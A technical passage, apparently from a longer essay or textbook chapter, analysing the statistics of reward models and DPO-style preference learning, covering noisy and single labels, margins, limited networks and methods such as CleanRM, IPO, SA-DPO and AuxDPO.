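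Random flips at an unknown rate are less harmful than errors that depend on the response, because they leave the order of each pair intact. When errors depend on the response, neither the size nor the direction of the correction is known. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that such error rates generally cannot be identified from noisy labels alone, and add a small set of clean labels to estimate them.

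Their method covers feedback on single responses, such as likes. It trains a network to predict two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a negative label, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a positive label. It then converts each observed label r, which is 1 or 0, into an estimate of the true label:

(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

With μ at 25 per cent and ν at 5 per cent, a positive label becomes 1.36 and a negative one becomes −0.07. If 47 per cent of the observed labels are positive, these estimates average 0.60, which is the true share of positives. The network learns the error rates by making the estimates resemble the clean labels of similar responses. The final reward model uses Natarajan and colleagues' correction with a separate pair of rates for each response.

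Pan and colleagues prove that this corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are right. The clean labels must therefore cover the kinds of responses on which raters err, and they must come from people who don't share the raters' bias, since experts who also overrate long answers would make the same mistake.

A small clean sample can be more useful than any number of ordinary labels. If experts judged 100 cases like the concise and long answers, the concise answer would win a majority about 97 per cent of the time. But the same sample would give only a rough estimate of the error rates. It would contain about 60 cases in which the concise answer is better, enough to estimate the 25 per cent error rate to within about 11 points. Even with unlimited ordinary labels, the corrected preference could then be anywhere from 52 to 71 per cent. Pooling many prompts would narrow this range if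 the same bias affects them all.

Other remedies depend on the cause of the error. To reduce the effect of length, a developer could have raters compare answers of similar length. Subtracting an estimated length bonus from the scores is riskier, because the labels can't show how much of the bonus reflects useful detail. To measure how much raters favor agreement with the user, a developer could show the user's opinion to one group of raters, hide it from another, and compare the groups' choices between the same two responses. Someone must still decide whether the opinion should affect the labels.

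When raters can't see a flaw, the rating task has to provide the information they're missing. For the coding assistant, developers could run hidden tests and show raters the results, or delay the label until someone has used the code. For questions about a long text, they could give raters more time or point them to the relevant passages.

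## One label for each pair of responses

Every minimiser so far depends on the true preference probability, η, which a developer could learn from unlimited labels for each pair. In many preference datasets, though, only one rater has judged each pair. If raters prefer one response 70 per cent of the time, a single label gives an observed frequency of either 1 or 0. Adding more pairs with one label each doesn't reveal η for the original pair.

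Datasets with repeated human labels exist, but they are small. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses three, with 3,217 to 21,000 pairs and an average of 3.5 to 7.6 labels per pair. Even with four labels per pair, all the raters agree about a quarter of the time when η is 0.7.

A developer can therefore learn probabilities only by pooling labels from similar prompts and responses. Suppose 400 prompts each have a concise answer and a long one, with one label per prompt, and 280 labels favour the concise answer. A reward model whose only input is length estimates a 70 per cent probability that raters prefer the concise answer on each prompt. A model that can score every answer separately fits all 400 labels exactly, and predicts that raters always prefer the concise answer on 280 prompts and never on the other 120. The labels are compatible with both conclusions,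 so the choice of model determines which one the developer reaches.

### Three responses with one label each

Suppose again that responses A, B and C have rewards of 2.2, 1.1 and 0, and that raters label each of the three pairs once. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the true rewards give an average logistic loss of 0.227. Doubling every gap between scores lowers the loss to 0.074, and gaps of 10 between A and B and between B and C lower it to 0.00003. The loss approaches zero as the gaps grow but never reaches zero, so no finite scores minimise the loss.

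If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response wins one of its two comparisons. Minimising the loss makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number, so all three scores are equal.

With these rewards, the three labels give the true order 51 per cent of the time, a wrong order 38 per cent of the time and a cycle 11 per cent of the time. The best-fitting scores are therefore either infinitely far apart or tied, and never 1.1 apart. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly in this example and the logistic loss is Fisher consistent, so the only problem is that there are too few labels.

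### When a finite fit exists

In 1957, Ford found the exact condition for a finite Bradley–Terry fit, as Fang and colleagues explain. For every division of the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other. If one group had beaten the other without ever losing to it, raising all the winning group's scores by the same amount would keep lowering the loss, because the gaps within each group would stay the same.

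This is much stricter than the condition for unlimited labels, where nine comparisons can be enough for ten responses. With one label per pair, nine comparisons never allow a finite fit, because connecting every response to every other through chains of wins takes at least ten. A rater who ranks four responses supplies six comparisons, but these all follow a single order, so they don't allow a finite fit on their own. If each prompt has two responses and one label, a finite fit is impossible unless the model shares information between prompts.

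One label per pair can be enough when the same items appear in many comparisons. Fang and colleagues report that, for n items paired at random, the fitted scores all converge to the true ones as n grows if each item is compared with at least a constant multiple of log n others. For a leaderboard of 1,000 language models, log n is only about 7. But a response to a prompt is usually compared with just a few others.

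### Penalties and early stopping

Developers can keep scores finite by penalising large ones. Suppose a pair has a single label favouring A over B, and the penalty is λu²/2, where u is the score gap. With λ at 0.1, the best gap is 1.63, which gives a predicted preference for A of 84 per cent. With λ at 0.01, it is 3.36, or 97 per cent. The label determines only the sign of the gap, while its size depends on the penalty. Setting λ to 0.23 would give 75 per cent for every isolated pair with one label, whether the true preference was 55 per cent or 99.

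Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. If the gap u starts at zero and the steps are small, it satisfies u + e^u = 1 + t, where t is the step size times the number of steps. The gap is 0.44 when t is 1, 2.18 when t is 10 and 4.57 when t is 100. Further training widens it slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in t. The gap then depends on the training schedule as well as the labels, which is a problem for Fisher's definition.

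Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* why stopping training early can help. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and two others have rewards of 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, full training puts its estimated reward infinitely far above that of the best response.

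After a single gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first response typically has 731 wins and 269 losses against the second. With one further loss, its difference is 461, compared with 1 for the third response, so the best response still scores highest. But this rule also favors responses that appear often, so one that wins 60 of 100 comparisons scores higher than one that wins nine of ten.

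### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Infinite gaps can cancel the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. The ideal odds of producing A instead of B are the starting odds times e^(u/τ), so a language model trained with an infinite u never produces B, however large τ is.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO partly to avoid this. They point out that a true preference of 80 per cent can easily look like certainty in a small sample. It always does with one label, and it does 52 per cent of the time with three. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is usually underfitted, meaning that training stops or a penalty takes effect before the gaps become very large. The finite gaps keep the language model close to its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although its users can also stop training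 early.

IPO's squared loss keeps the target finite even when all the labels agree. With a single label, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one have risen by 1/(2τ) from their starting value. If the two responses were equally likely at the start and τ is 1, the chosen response ends up with 62 per cent of their combined probability. It would have 57 per cent with unlimited labels and a true preference of 80 per cent, so the single label exaggerates the preference only moderately. With τ at 0.1, the target is still finite, but the chosen response would have 99.3 per cent after one label.

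IPO's squared loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) therefore objects that IPO doesn't keep each probability close to its starting value.

### What repeated labels can measure

If raters labelled the same pair n times, the standard error of the estimated log-odds would be about 1/√(nη(1 − η)). This follows from the Fisher information formula in the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun. Fisher information measures how much each label reveals about the log-odds.

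| True preference | Log-odds | Standard error with 100 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 400 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 | 533 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 | 10,101 |

At 75 per cent, 100 labels give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 66 to 83 per cent. At 99 per cent the formula is unreliable, because all 100 labels agree 37 per cent of the time, which makes the estimate infinite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, puts the cost of human labels at $2 to $5 per comparison, so 100 labels for one pair would cost $200 to $500.

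The handbook recommends three raters per pair and discarding pairs on which fewer than 70 per cent agree. With three raters, only unanimous pairs remain, so every observed frequency is again 0 or 1. Filtering also makes the reward model learn exaggerated preferences. If the true preference for a response is 75 per cent, that response wins 96 per cent of the remaining pairs, and its log-odds triple from 1.10 to 3.30. Collecting more data this way would not correct the exaggeration.

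### Learning from many different pairs

A simple way to share information across pairs is to make the score a weighted sum of features that a language model computes for each response. Liu, Shi and Sun note that training then becomes logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected responses' features. Every label helps estimate the same weights, even if no pair appears twice.

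A finite fit exists unless some change in the weights would favour the chosen response in at least one comparison and the rejected response in none. With 4,096 features and fewer comparisons than that, some set of weights will normally put every chosen response ahead. Scaling up those weights always lowers the loss further, so the gaps still grow without limit.

When there are many more labels than features, the typical error in score gaps, according to large-sample theory, is √(d/(nη(1 − η))), where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. This assumes that the features can represent the true reward and that most preferences are close to η. With 4,096 features, 100,000 labels and preferences near 75 per cent, the error is about 0.47. That is about twice the error from 100 labels on a single pair, but it applies to all pairs like those in the data.

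In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that the error for linear rewards within a known range falls in proportion to √(d/n). To keep training from favoring responses whose high scores are uncertain, they proposed reducing each score according to its uncertainty, with larger reductions for responses that raters have rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues later acknowledged that a neural network's rewards may have no known range and that estimating their uncertainty takes a lot of computation.

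### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues extend this theory to other classes of score functions and identify two properties that make the correct order easier to learn. The first, the margin, is the gap between two responses' true scores. The second, connectivity, measures how well the compared pairs constrain the scores of the responses that matter at test time.

Connectivity is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of score functions that the model can represent. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two functions' score gaps on the compared pairs. The denominator is the test-time variance of the difference between the two functions. Connectivity is zero in the earlier example where raters never compare a short response with a long one.

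For A, B and C, connectivity is 3 if raters compare all pairs equally often and the test also treats the responses equally. If 80 per cent of comparisons are between A and B, 15 per cent between B and C and 5 per cent between A and C, connectivity falls to 0.88. The bound on the average squared error in score gaps then becomes 3.4 times larger, because it is inversely proportional to connectivity. This difference matters only in finite samples.

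A model can misorder a pair only if its error in estimating the gap is at least as large as the true gap. Suppose the average squared error is 0.1 and 90 per cent of pairs have a true gap of at least 1. At most 10 per cent of pairs can have an error of 1 or more, so the model orders at least 80 per cent correctly. If the true gaps were half as large, the same argument would guarantee only 50 per cent. Large gaps thus make the order easier to learn, but they also make preferences nearly certain, which makes the exact size of a gap harder to estimate.

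In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, which increased the smallest gap between them. Accuracy rose most when there were few labels. In another simulation, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but wasn't always good when it was high. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the gaps were already large.

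They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback test, with labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average fitted gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
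| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP's higher connectivity could explain why it did better than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller gaps. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. The fitted gaps are also far too large to be accurate log-odds. A gap of 10 implies a 99.995 per cent probability that one response is preferred, yet the models ordered 18 to 26 per cent of pairs wrongly.

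### Sampling error and misfit

More labels reduce sampling error but not the error from preferences that no score can reproduce. Pukdee and colleagues separated the two in a simulation that increased the number of labels from 128 to 131,072. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it didn't. The error stayed higher in the second case even though the scores came about as close to the best possible ones as in the first.

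Wills and colleagues prove a bound that treats these sources of error separately. It applies to networks with scores clipped to lie between −B and B, which also guarantees that a single label can't produce an infinite gap. With probability at least 1 − a, the excess loss is at most

network error + I/24 + 8R + 2M√(log(2/a)/(2n)).

The first two terms, for the network's approximation error and the triangle-curl, also appear in Wills and colleagues' bound for unlimited labels. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks could fit random labels on n examples, and M is log(1 + e^(2B)), the largest possible loss on one comparison. A larger network reduces the first term but can increase R, and they don't say which size is best. If training stops before reaching the lowest loss on the sample, the bound grows by the difference.

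The bound is useful for separating the causes of error, but it is too loose to predict performance. With B at 2.2, 100,000 labels and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is 0.038, as large as the excess loss in the earlier cycle with preferences of two thirds. An excess loss of that size allows a shortfall in accuracy of 28 percentage points. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take 1.4 million labels.

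### One pass through the data or several

During the first pass through a dataset, each label is new to the network, so each update follows the slope of the population loss on average. In later passes, the network has already been trained on the labels and can lower its training loss by memorising them.

Developers were trying to prevent this before reward models for language models became common. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the reward model learned from only a few thousand pairs of video clips. The researchers added noise to its input, penalised large outputs and adjusted the strength of regularisation during training.

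Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of repeated passes over the training data on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's dialogue data but replaced the human labels with choices simulated from a 6-billion-parameter reward model under the Bradley–Terry model. The loss on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes. The simulated preferences came from a single reward function, so this overfitting occurred without biased raters or cyclic preferences.

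The proposed remedy, iterative data smoothing, replaces each label after every pass with a mixture of the old label and the model's prediction. With suitable step sizes, scores for frequently compared pairs adjust before their labels soften, while labels for rarely compared pairs soften before their scores move far. In the same experiments, the loss on new comparisons kept falling with this method. But when some labels favor each response in a pair, the method's only fixed point gives both responses equal scores, so it also depends on stopping at the right time.

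Reports from 2025 on larger models mostly favour a single pass over the training data. The report on *Command A* (2025), a language model from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when its reward model was trained on the same data twice. Cohere also replaced certain labels with a target of 0.999, which limits the ideal gap to 6.9. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one pass worked better than longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *RLBFF* (2025) used one pass for reward models that output a score and three for generative ones, which express their judgement in words.

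The evidence is mixed, however. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls one pass common practice but cites several projects that got strong results with two or more, and its own experiments included one, two and three. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still advises a single pass. The right number probably depends on the learning rate and dataset size, since two passes at a low learning rate can change the scores less than one pass at a high rate.

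A benchmark that measures only accuracy would miss the damage done when a model's reward gaps grow too wide. Suppose a model orders every pair correctly and, for every pair, raters prefer the better response 75 per cent of the time. With reward gaps of 1.10, the model's accuracy is 75 per cent and its loss is 0.562. If further training widens the gaps to 4.40, its accuracy is unchanged but its loss rises to 1.112. In reinforcement learning, the wider gaps would act like making the penalty on drift four times weaker.

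Developers can detect it without repeated labels, because the average loss on new pairs with one label each is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. In this example, developers with 10,000 held-out labels could estimate the loss of 0.562 with a standard error of about 0.005. That is precise enough to choose when to stop training, but it doesn't show how close the model is to the lowest possible loss, which depends on the unknown preference probabilities.

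## Networks that cannot represent every function

A network might be unable to reproduce the preferences in its training data, even with unlimited labels. Classical Fisher consistency ignores this problem because it takes the minimum over all measurable functions, which include practically any rule for scoring responses. A real network can represent only some of these functions. It may have to fit some pairs badly to fit others well, and the compromise with the lowest logistic loss may not give the best ranking.

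### A consistent loss that picks the worse ranking

Suppose a reward model scores each response as w times its length in hundreds of words. In 80 per cent of comparisons, one response is 100 words longer than the other, and raters prefer the longer one 75 per cent of the time. In the remaining 20 per cent, one response is 400 words longer, and raters prefer the shorter one 90 per cent of the time. Each prompt has only two responses, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

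A network that could score each response separately would rank every pair correctly and predict 78 per cent of labels. The length model can only reward length everywhere, which predicts 62 per cent of labels, or penalise it everywhere, which predicts 38 per cent. The logistic loss is smallest at w = −0.12, so training with unlimited labels produces a model that penalises length, the worse option, and misranks 80 per cent of pairs.

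This happens because changing w changes the score gap four times as much for pairs whose lengths differ by 400 words as for pairs whose lengths differ by 100. Starting from w = 0, a small increase in w lowers the loss on the 100-word pairs at a rate of 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.20, but raises it on the 400-word pairs at a rate of 0.2 × 4 × 0.40 = 0.32. The misranking loss counts every comparison equally, however far apart the scores are.

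### H-consistency and minimisability gaps

Statisticians write H for the class of functions that a model can represent. Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong developed H-consistency in 2022 to give guarantees within such a class, and Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, apply it to preference learning. A loss is H-consistent if there is a single function Γ, with Γ(0) = 0, such that every h in H satisfies

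(error of h − lowest error in H) + M ≤ Γ((loss of h − lowest loss in H) + M′),

whatever the data distribution. Γ must be concave and must never decrease. "Error" means misranking error, and "loss" means the surrogate loss.

M and M′ are the minimisability gaps for the error and the loss. Each gap is the lowest average that a single member of H can reach, minus the average that would be possible if the best member could be chosen separately for each pair. In the length example, the best single w has a loss of 0.686, while choosing w separately for each pair would give 0.515, so M′ is 0.171. For the misranking error, the figures are 0.38 and 0.22, so M is 0.16.

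The earlier square-root bound, Γ(t) = √(2t), holds for this class, so the logistic loss is H-consistent here. The trained model has the lowest loss in H, but its error is 0.24 above the lowest in H. The inequality becomes 0.24 + 0.16 ≤ √(2 × 0.171) = 0.58, which is true but doesn't require the excess error to be zero. H-consistency therefore guarantees little when the gap for the surrogate loss is large.

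Both gaps are zero if H contains all measurable functions. Mohri and Zhong also prove that the gap for the logistic loss is zero if the Bradley–Terry model holds and H contains the true reward. Wills and colleagues' bound needs no gaps because it compares the reward model with the best of all functions, so its excess loss already includes the error from what the network can't represent.

### A pair that the network can barely separate

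Mohri and Zhong prove that for some classes no useful Γ exists. They make three assumptions about H:

- H contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of zero.
- For every pair of responses and either order, some member of H ranks the pair in that order.
- For every ε above zero, there is a pair of different responses to some prompt whose scores no member of H can separate by ε or more.

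The third assumption is called equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the usual property of that name. It could hold for responses that the network represents almost identically.

Consider two answers that differ by one digit in a phone number, and suppose that no member of H can separate their scores by more than 0.01. The data contain only this pair, and raters always choose the correct number. The proof then goes as follows:

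1. Some member of H ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest error in H is 0.
2. The zero function gives a tie. Mohri and Zhong treat a tie as a choice of the first response listed, and they list the wrong answer first, so the zero function's error is 1.
3. The zero function's logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693. The best member of H can put the correct answer only 0.01 ahead, so its loss is at least 0.688. The zero function's excess loss is therefore at most 0.005.
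4. There is only one pair, so switching between members of H gains nothing and both minimisability gaps are zero.
5. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ Γ(0.005).

By the third assumption, the network can separate some other pairs even less. For a pair whose largest possible gap is 0.0001, the same steps give 1 ≤ Γ(0.00005). Repeating this with smaller and smaller gaps shows that any Γ continuous at zero must have Γ(0) ≥ 1. Since Γ never decreases, it is at least 1 everywhere. An error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee doesn't restrict it.

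How ties are treated makes no real difference. A network that scores the wrong answer very slightly higher than the right one has an error of 1 under any convention for ties, and its excess loss is at most 0.01.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The exact minimiser ranks the two phone numbers correctly. So does every other network with a loss below 0.693, because only a positive gap in favour of the correct answer can bring the loss below that of a tie. A network whose loss is within 0.005 of the minimum may still get the order wrong. The theorem thus rules out a single guarantee that covers near-minimisers on every distribution, but it doesn't show that DPO's minimiser is wrong on any given dataset. (The exact minimiser is wrong in the length example, but because of a minimisability gap, which a distribution with only one pair can't have.)

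The abstract of *Mind the Gap* claims more than the proof shows when it describes driving the surrogate loss to zero while the ranking error stays high. If the logistic loss itself were close to zero, errors would be rare, because the loss on every misranked label is at least 0.69. The proof is about excess loss, and in the phone-number example even the best network has a loss of 0.688.

The third assumption also excludes many networks. If a network can separate two responses, multiplying its final layer by a large enough number can separate them by any amount. A class that allows unlimited scaling therefore can't satisfy both the second and third assumptions. A class on a finite set of prompts and responses can't satisfy both either, because some pair is the hardest to separate, and its largest possible gap is above zero. The practical concern remains in finite cases, since a network that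 can separate some pair by only 0.01 may need extremely precise training to rank it correctly.

Mohri and Zhong prove that, for finite data, consistency still holds if raters always agree on each pair and the network can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores. Human raters often disagree, so this exception doesn't cover most preference data.

### Adding a margin

The proposed remedy is to require a minimum gap γ, called a margin, between the scores of any two responses. If every member of H met this requirement and could reach a gap of exactly γ in either direction, the logistic loss would satisfy the inequality with Γ(t) = t/γ. When the minimisability gaps are zero and γ is 1, an excess loss of 0.02 would then mean an excess error of at most 2 percentage points, compared with 20 under the square-root bound.

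Ordinary networks can't maintain such a margin because their scores change continuously with the prompt's numerical representation. If a network scores a short answer above a long one, and the representation changes gradually until the order reverses, the gap between the two scores must pass through zero.

Mohri and Zhong therefore add a margin to the loss by replacing L(u) with L(u − γ), which penalises a correct ranking if the gap is small. Their bound for this margin-shifted loss has an extra term, equal to the lowest shifted loss achievable on each pair divided by L(−γ), minus the lowest achievable error. On the phone-number pair with γ = 1, the extra term is 0.994, so the new bound is almost as uninformative as the old one on the distribution that motivated it.

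Disagreement between raters also weakens the bound. If raters choose the better response 75 per cent of the time for every pair, the extra term is 0.51 even for an unlimited network, which is more than the largest possible excess error of 0.50. Mohri and Zhong call a margin "both necessary and sufficient" for H-consistency, but their bound for the shifted loss is useful mainly when raters nearly always agree and the network can easily exceed the margin.

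A margin also changes the scores that training recovers from unlimited labels. With γ = 1, the best gap rises from 1.10 to 1.78 for a preference of 75 per cent, and from 2.20 to 3.10 for 90 per cent. Two gaps of 1.78 add up to 3.56 rather than the required 3.10, so no scores for responses A, B and C from the earlier example fit all three pairs, even though the Bradley–Terry model holds.

A uniform margin does the most harm to near-synonyms. Suppose raters are evenly split between two paraphrases. With unlimited labels the best reward gap is zero, but with a single label the loss pushes the chosen paraphrase ahead. When the two rewards are equal, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.73 with a margin of 1 and 0.50 without one. The network may fit the label by exaggerating an irrelevant difference, such as word choice.

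Mohri and Zhong propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the responses. They measure this difference as one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, and multiply it by about 3.4. Paraphrases at a distance of 0.02 get a margin of 0.07, and responses at a distance of 0.4 get one of 1.36. The two phone numbers would get almost no margin, although the digit that differs determines which answer is right. When a stronger reward model is available, they suggest using the gap between its scores instead.

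### Experiments with margins

Mohri and Zhong trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller preference dataset. They compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, an earlier method whose loss uses a fixed margin and omits the starting model. They split the test pairs at the median distance in meaning and called the closer half ambiguous. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

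| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Argilla, distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Argilla, ambiguous | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

SA-DPO's 11-point gain over DPO on the most ambiguous fifth of pairs is large enough to account for its whole improvement on ambiguous UltraFeedback pairs. SA-DPO gives the pairs in that fifth the smallest margins, so enforced separation probably doesn't explain the gain.

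SA-DPO also beat DPO in 58.5 per cent of comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 65 per cent. The Qwen models answered 200 conversational prompts in the style of MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, picked the winners, and no people judged the answers. The comparison was with DPO, so it doesn't show whether adapting the margin works better than fixing it.

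A test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms is harder to reconcile with the theory. DPO finished with a loss of 0.17 and a typical score gap of 1.70, while SA-DPO finished with 0.003 and 6.32. A gap of 6.32 implies a 99.8 per cent preference between two responses with nearly the same meaning, which is the kind of exaggeration SA-DPO was meant to prevent, although Mohri and Zhong count its lower loss as a success.

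They also argue that losses that grow faster on wrong rankings suit networks with a limited range of scores. On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy was 71.6 per cent with the logistic loss, 94.5 per cent with the squared loss and 99.7 per cent with a cubed hinge loss. Human labels are too inconsistent for a model to predict 99.7 per cent of new ones, so these figures probably measure how well a model trained with each loss fits the training labels. Losses that grow faster also give mistaken labels more influence.

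### How a limited language model distorts DPO

In DPO, the language model supplies the scores. A response's implicit reward is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. A language model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it can't produce every set of implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation can reverse preferences even when the Bradley–Terry model holds and labels are unlimited.

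Like an ordinary reward model, DPO provably finds the scores, among those its network can represent, whose predicted preference probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones. The average is weighted by the comparison distribution, so that distribution affects the result unless the network can represent the true reward.

In their example, a prompt has three responses, with rewards of 2 for the best, 1 for the middle and 0 for the worst. The language model has a single adjustable number, θ, and produces the best, middle and worst responses with probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The only way to make the middle response more likely relative to the worst is to raise θ, which makes the best response less likely relative to the worst by the same factor.

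If raters mostly compare the middle response with the worst, DPO raises θ to match their preference for the middle response, and the higher θ suppresses the best one. The table gives the results for τ = 1, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs.

| Training | Probability of best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons middle–worst | 16% | 0.87 |
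| DPO, equal shares | 48% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons best–middle | 50% | 1.20 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | 66% | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the language model worse than before training, even though every label came from raters who share the true reward. Reinforcement learning with the same one-number model improves it. But this comparison assumes a perfect reward model, and one with too few inputs can fail in the same way, as the length example shows.

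AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that different rewards can lead reinforcement learning to the same language model. When τ is large, so that θ stays close to zero, the result in this example depends only on the reward difference between the best and middle responses. Rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 for the best, middle and worst responses therefore have the same effect as 2, 1 and 0. DPO can represent the smaller rewards, but they don't match the raters' choices.

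AuxDPO adds an offset to each implicit reward, allowing only offsets that wouldn't change the result of reinforcement learning. Here it can add 1.5 to the rewards of both the best and middle responses, which changes the three rewards from 0.5, −0.5 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0. The model then matches every preference exactly, and the shares of the three pairs no longer matter. At τ = 1 it produces the best response 51 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for reinforcement learning, because the method is exact only in the limit of large τ.

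For a real language model, AuxDPO learns two offsets for each labelled pair. If the model has more weights than the data have responses, usually only offsets of zero meet the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO would then be the same as DPO. Gopalan and colleagues instead penalise violations within each batch and stop the offsets from shrinking to zero, so the method they tested enforces the constraint more loosely than the one in their proof.

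They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO, 31.7 per cent after IPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0 per cent on held-out questions. They report that AuxDPO's advantage was clear when they let only a small part of the network change, as the theory predicts. They didn't compare AuxDPO with reinforcement learning, whose result it is meant to reproduce.

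### Richer embeddings and conflicting preferences

A reward model computes each score from an embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to summarise a prompt and response, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. With a richer embedding, the model can distinguish more responses, but Dong and colleagues show that a richer embedding can also expose conflicts that no single score can fit.

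For each pair, let η̃ be the average of η over all pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from it. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL from η to η̃ + average KL from η̃ to σ(score gap).

Dong and colleagues call the first part the embedding loss because it measures the information that the embedding discards. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how far the scores are from fitting the preferences that remain visible. The same split applies to DPO's implicit rewards.

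The earlier example with a majority favourite shows how both parts change. Raters choose A over B and A over C 55 per cent of the time, and B over its flawed copy C 95 per cent of the time. With equal comparison shares and the best possible scores, the results are:

| | B and C share an embedding | B and C have different embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding loss | 0.165 | 0 |
| Agreement cost | 0 | 0.070 |
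| Total excess loss | 0.165 | 0.070 |
| Highest score | A | B |

The richer embedding lowers the total loss but moves the majority favourite from first place to second. If an embedding doesn't capture the flaw in C, the lopsided comparison between B and C can't distort the ranking, but the reward model also can't detect the flaw.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on three public datasets, using embeddings from pretrained sentence encoders. They built preferences from joke ratings in Jester and sushi rankings in Sushi, and used human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. In all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding gained dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

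That last finding can't describe the best possible scores if each larger embedding contains the smaller ones, as the theory assumes. The part of the network that computes the score could leave the added dimensions unused, so the lowest achievable loss would never rise. Dong and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on one part of the total falls while a lower bound on the other rises. An increase in the total would have to come from how they fitted the scores, for instance if gradient descent stopped short of the minimum.

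They also studied repeated rounds in which developers retrain the embedding and scores together while the language model shifts towards high-scoring responses. Neither the embedding's error nor the frequency of preference cycles is certain to fall each round, and the total excess loss rose in a ten-round simulation. The process settles only when all the responses that the language model still produces have the same score. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their update omits it, so training with that penalty could settle earlier.

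## Trained networks that depend on more than the data distribution

The results so far describe the function with the lowest loss, either among all functions or among those a network can represent. But a developer gets the weights the network had when training stopped. Under Fisher's definition, an estimate may depend on the data only through the empirical distribution, and ordinary training doesn't meet that requirement.

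### The duplication test

If a developer duplicates every data point, each point keeps the same share of the data, so the empirical distribution doesn't change and the estimate shouldn't either. The average of three heights of 160, 170 and 180 centimetres is still 170. The variance formula that divides by n − 1 fails this test because its result falls from 100 to 80.

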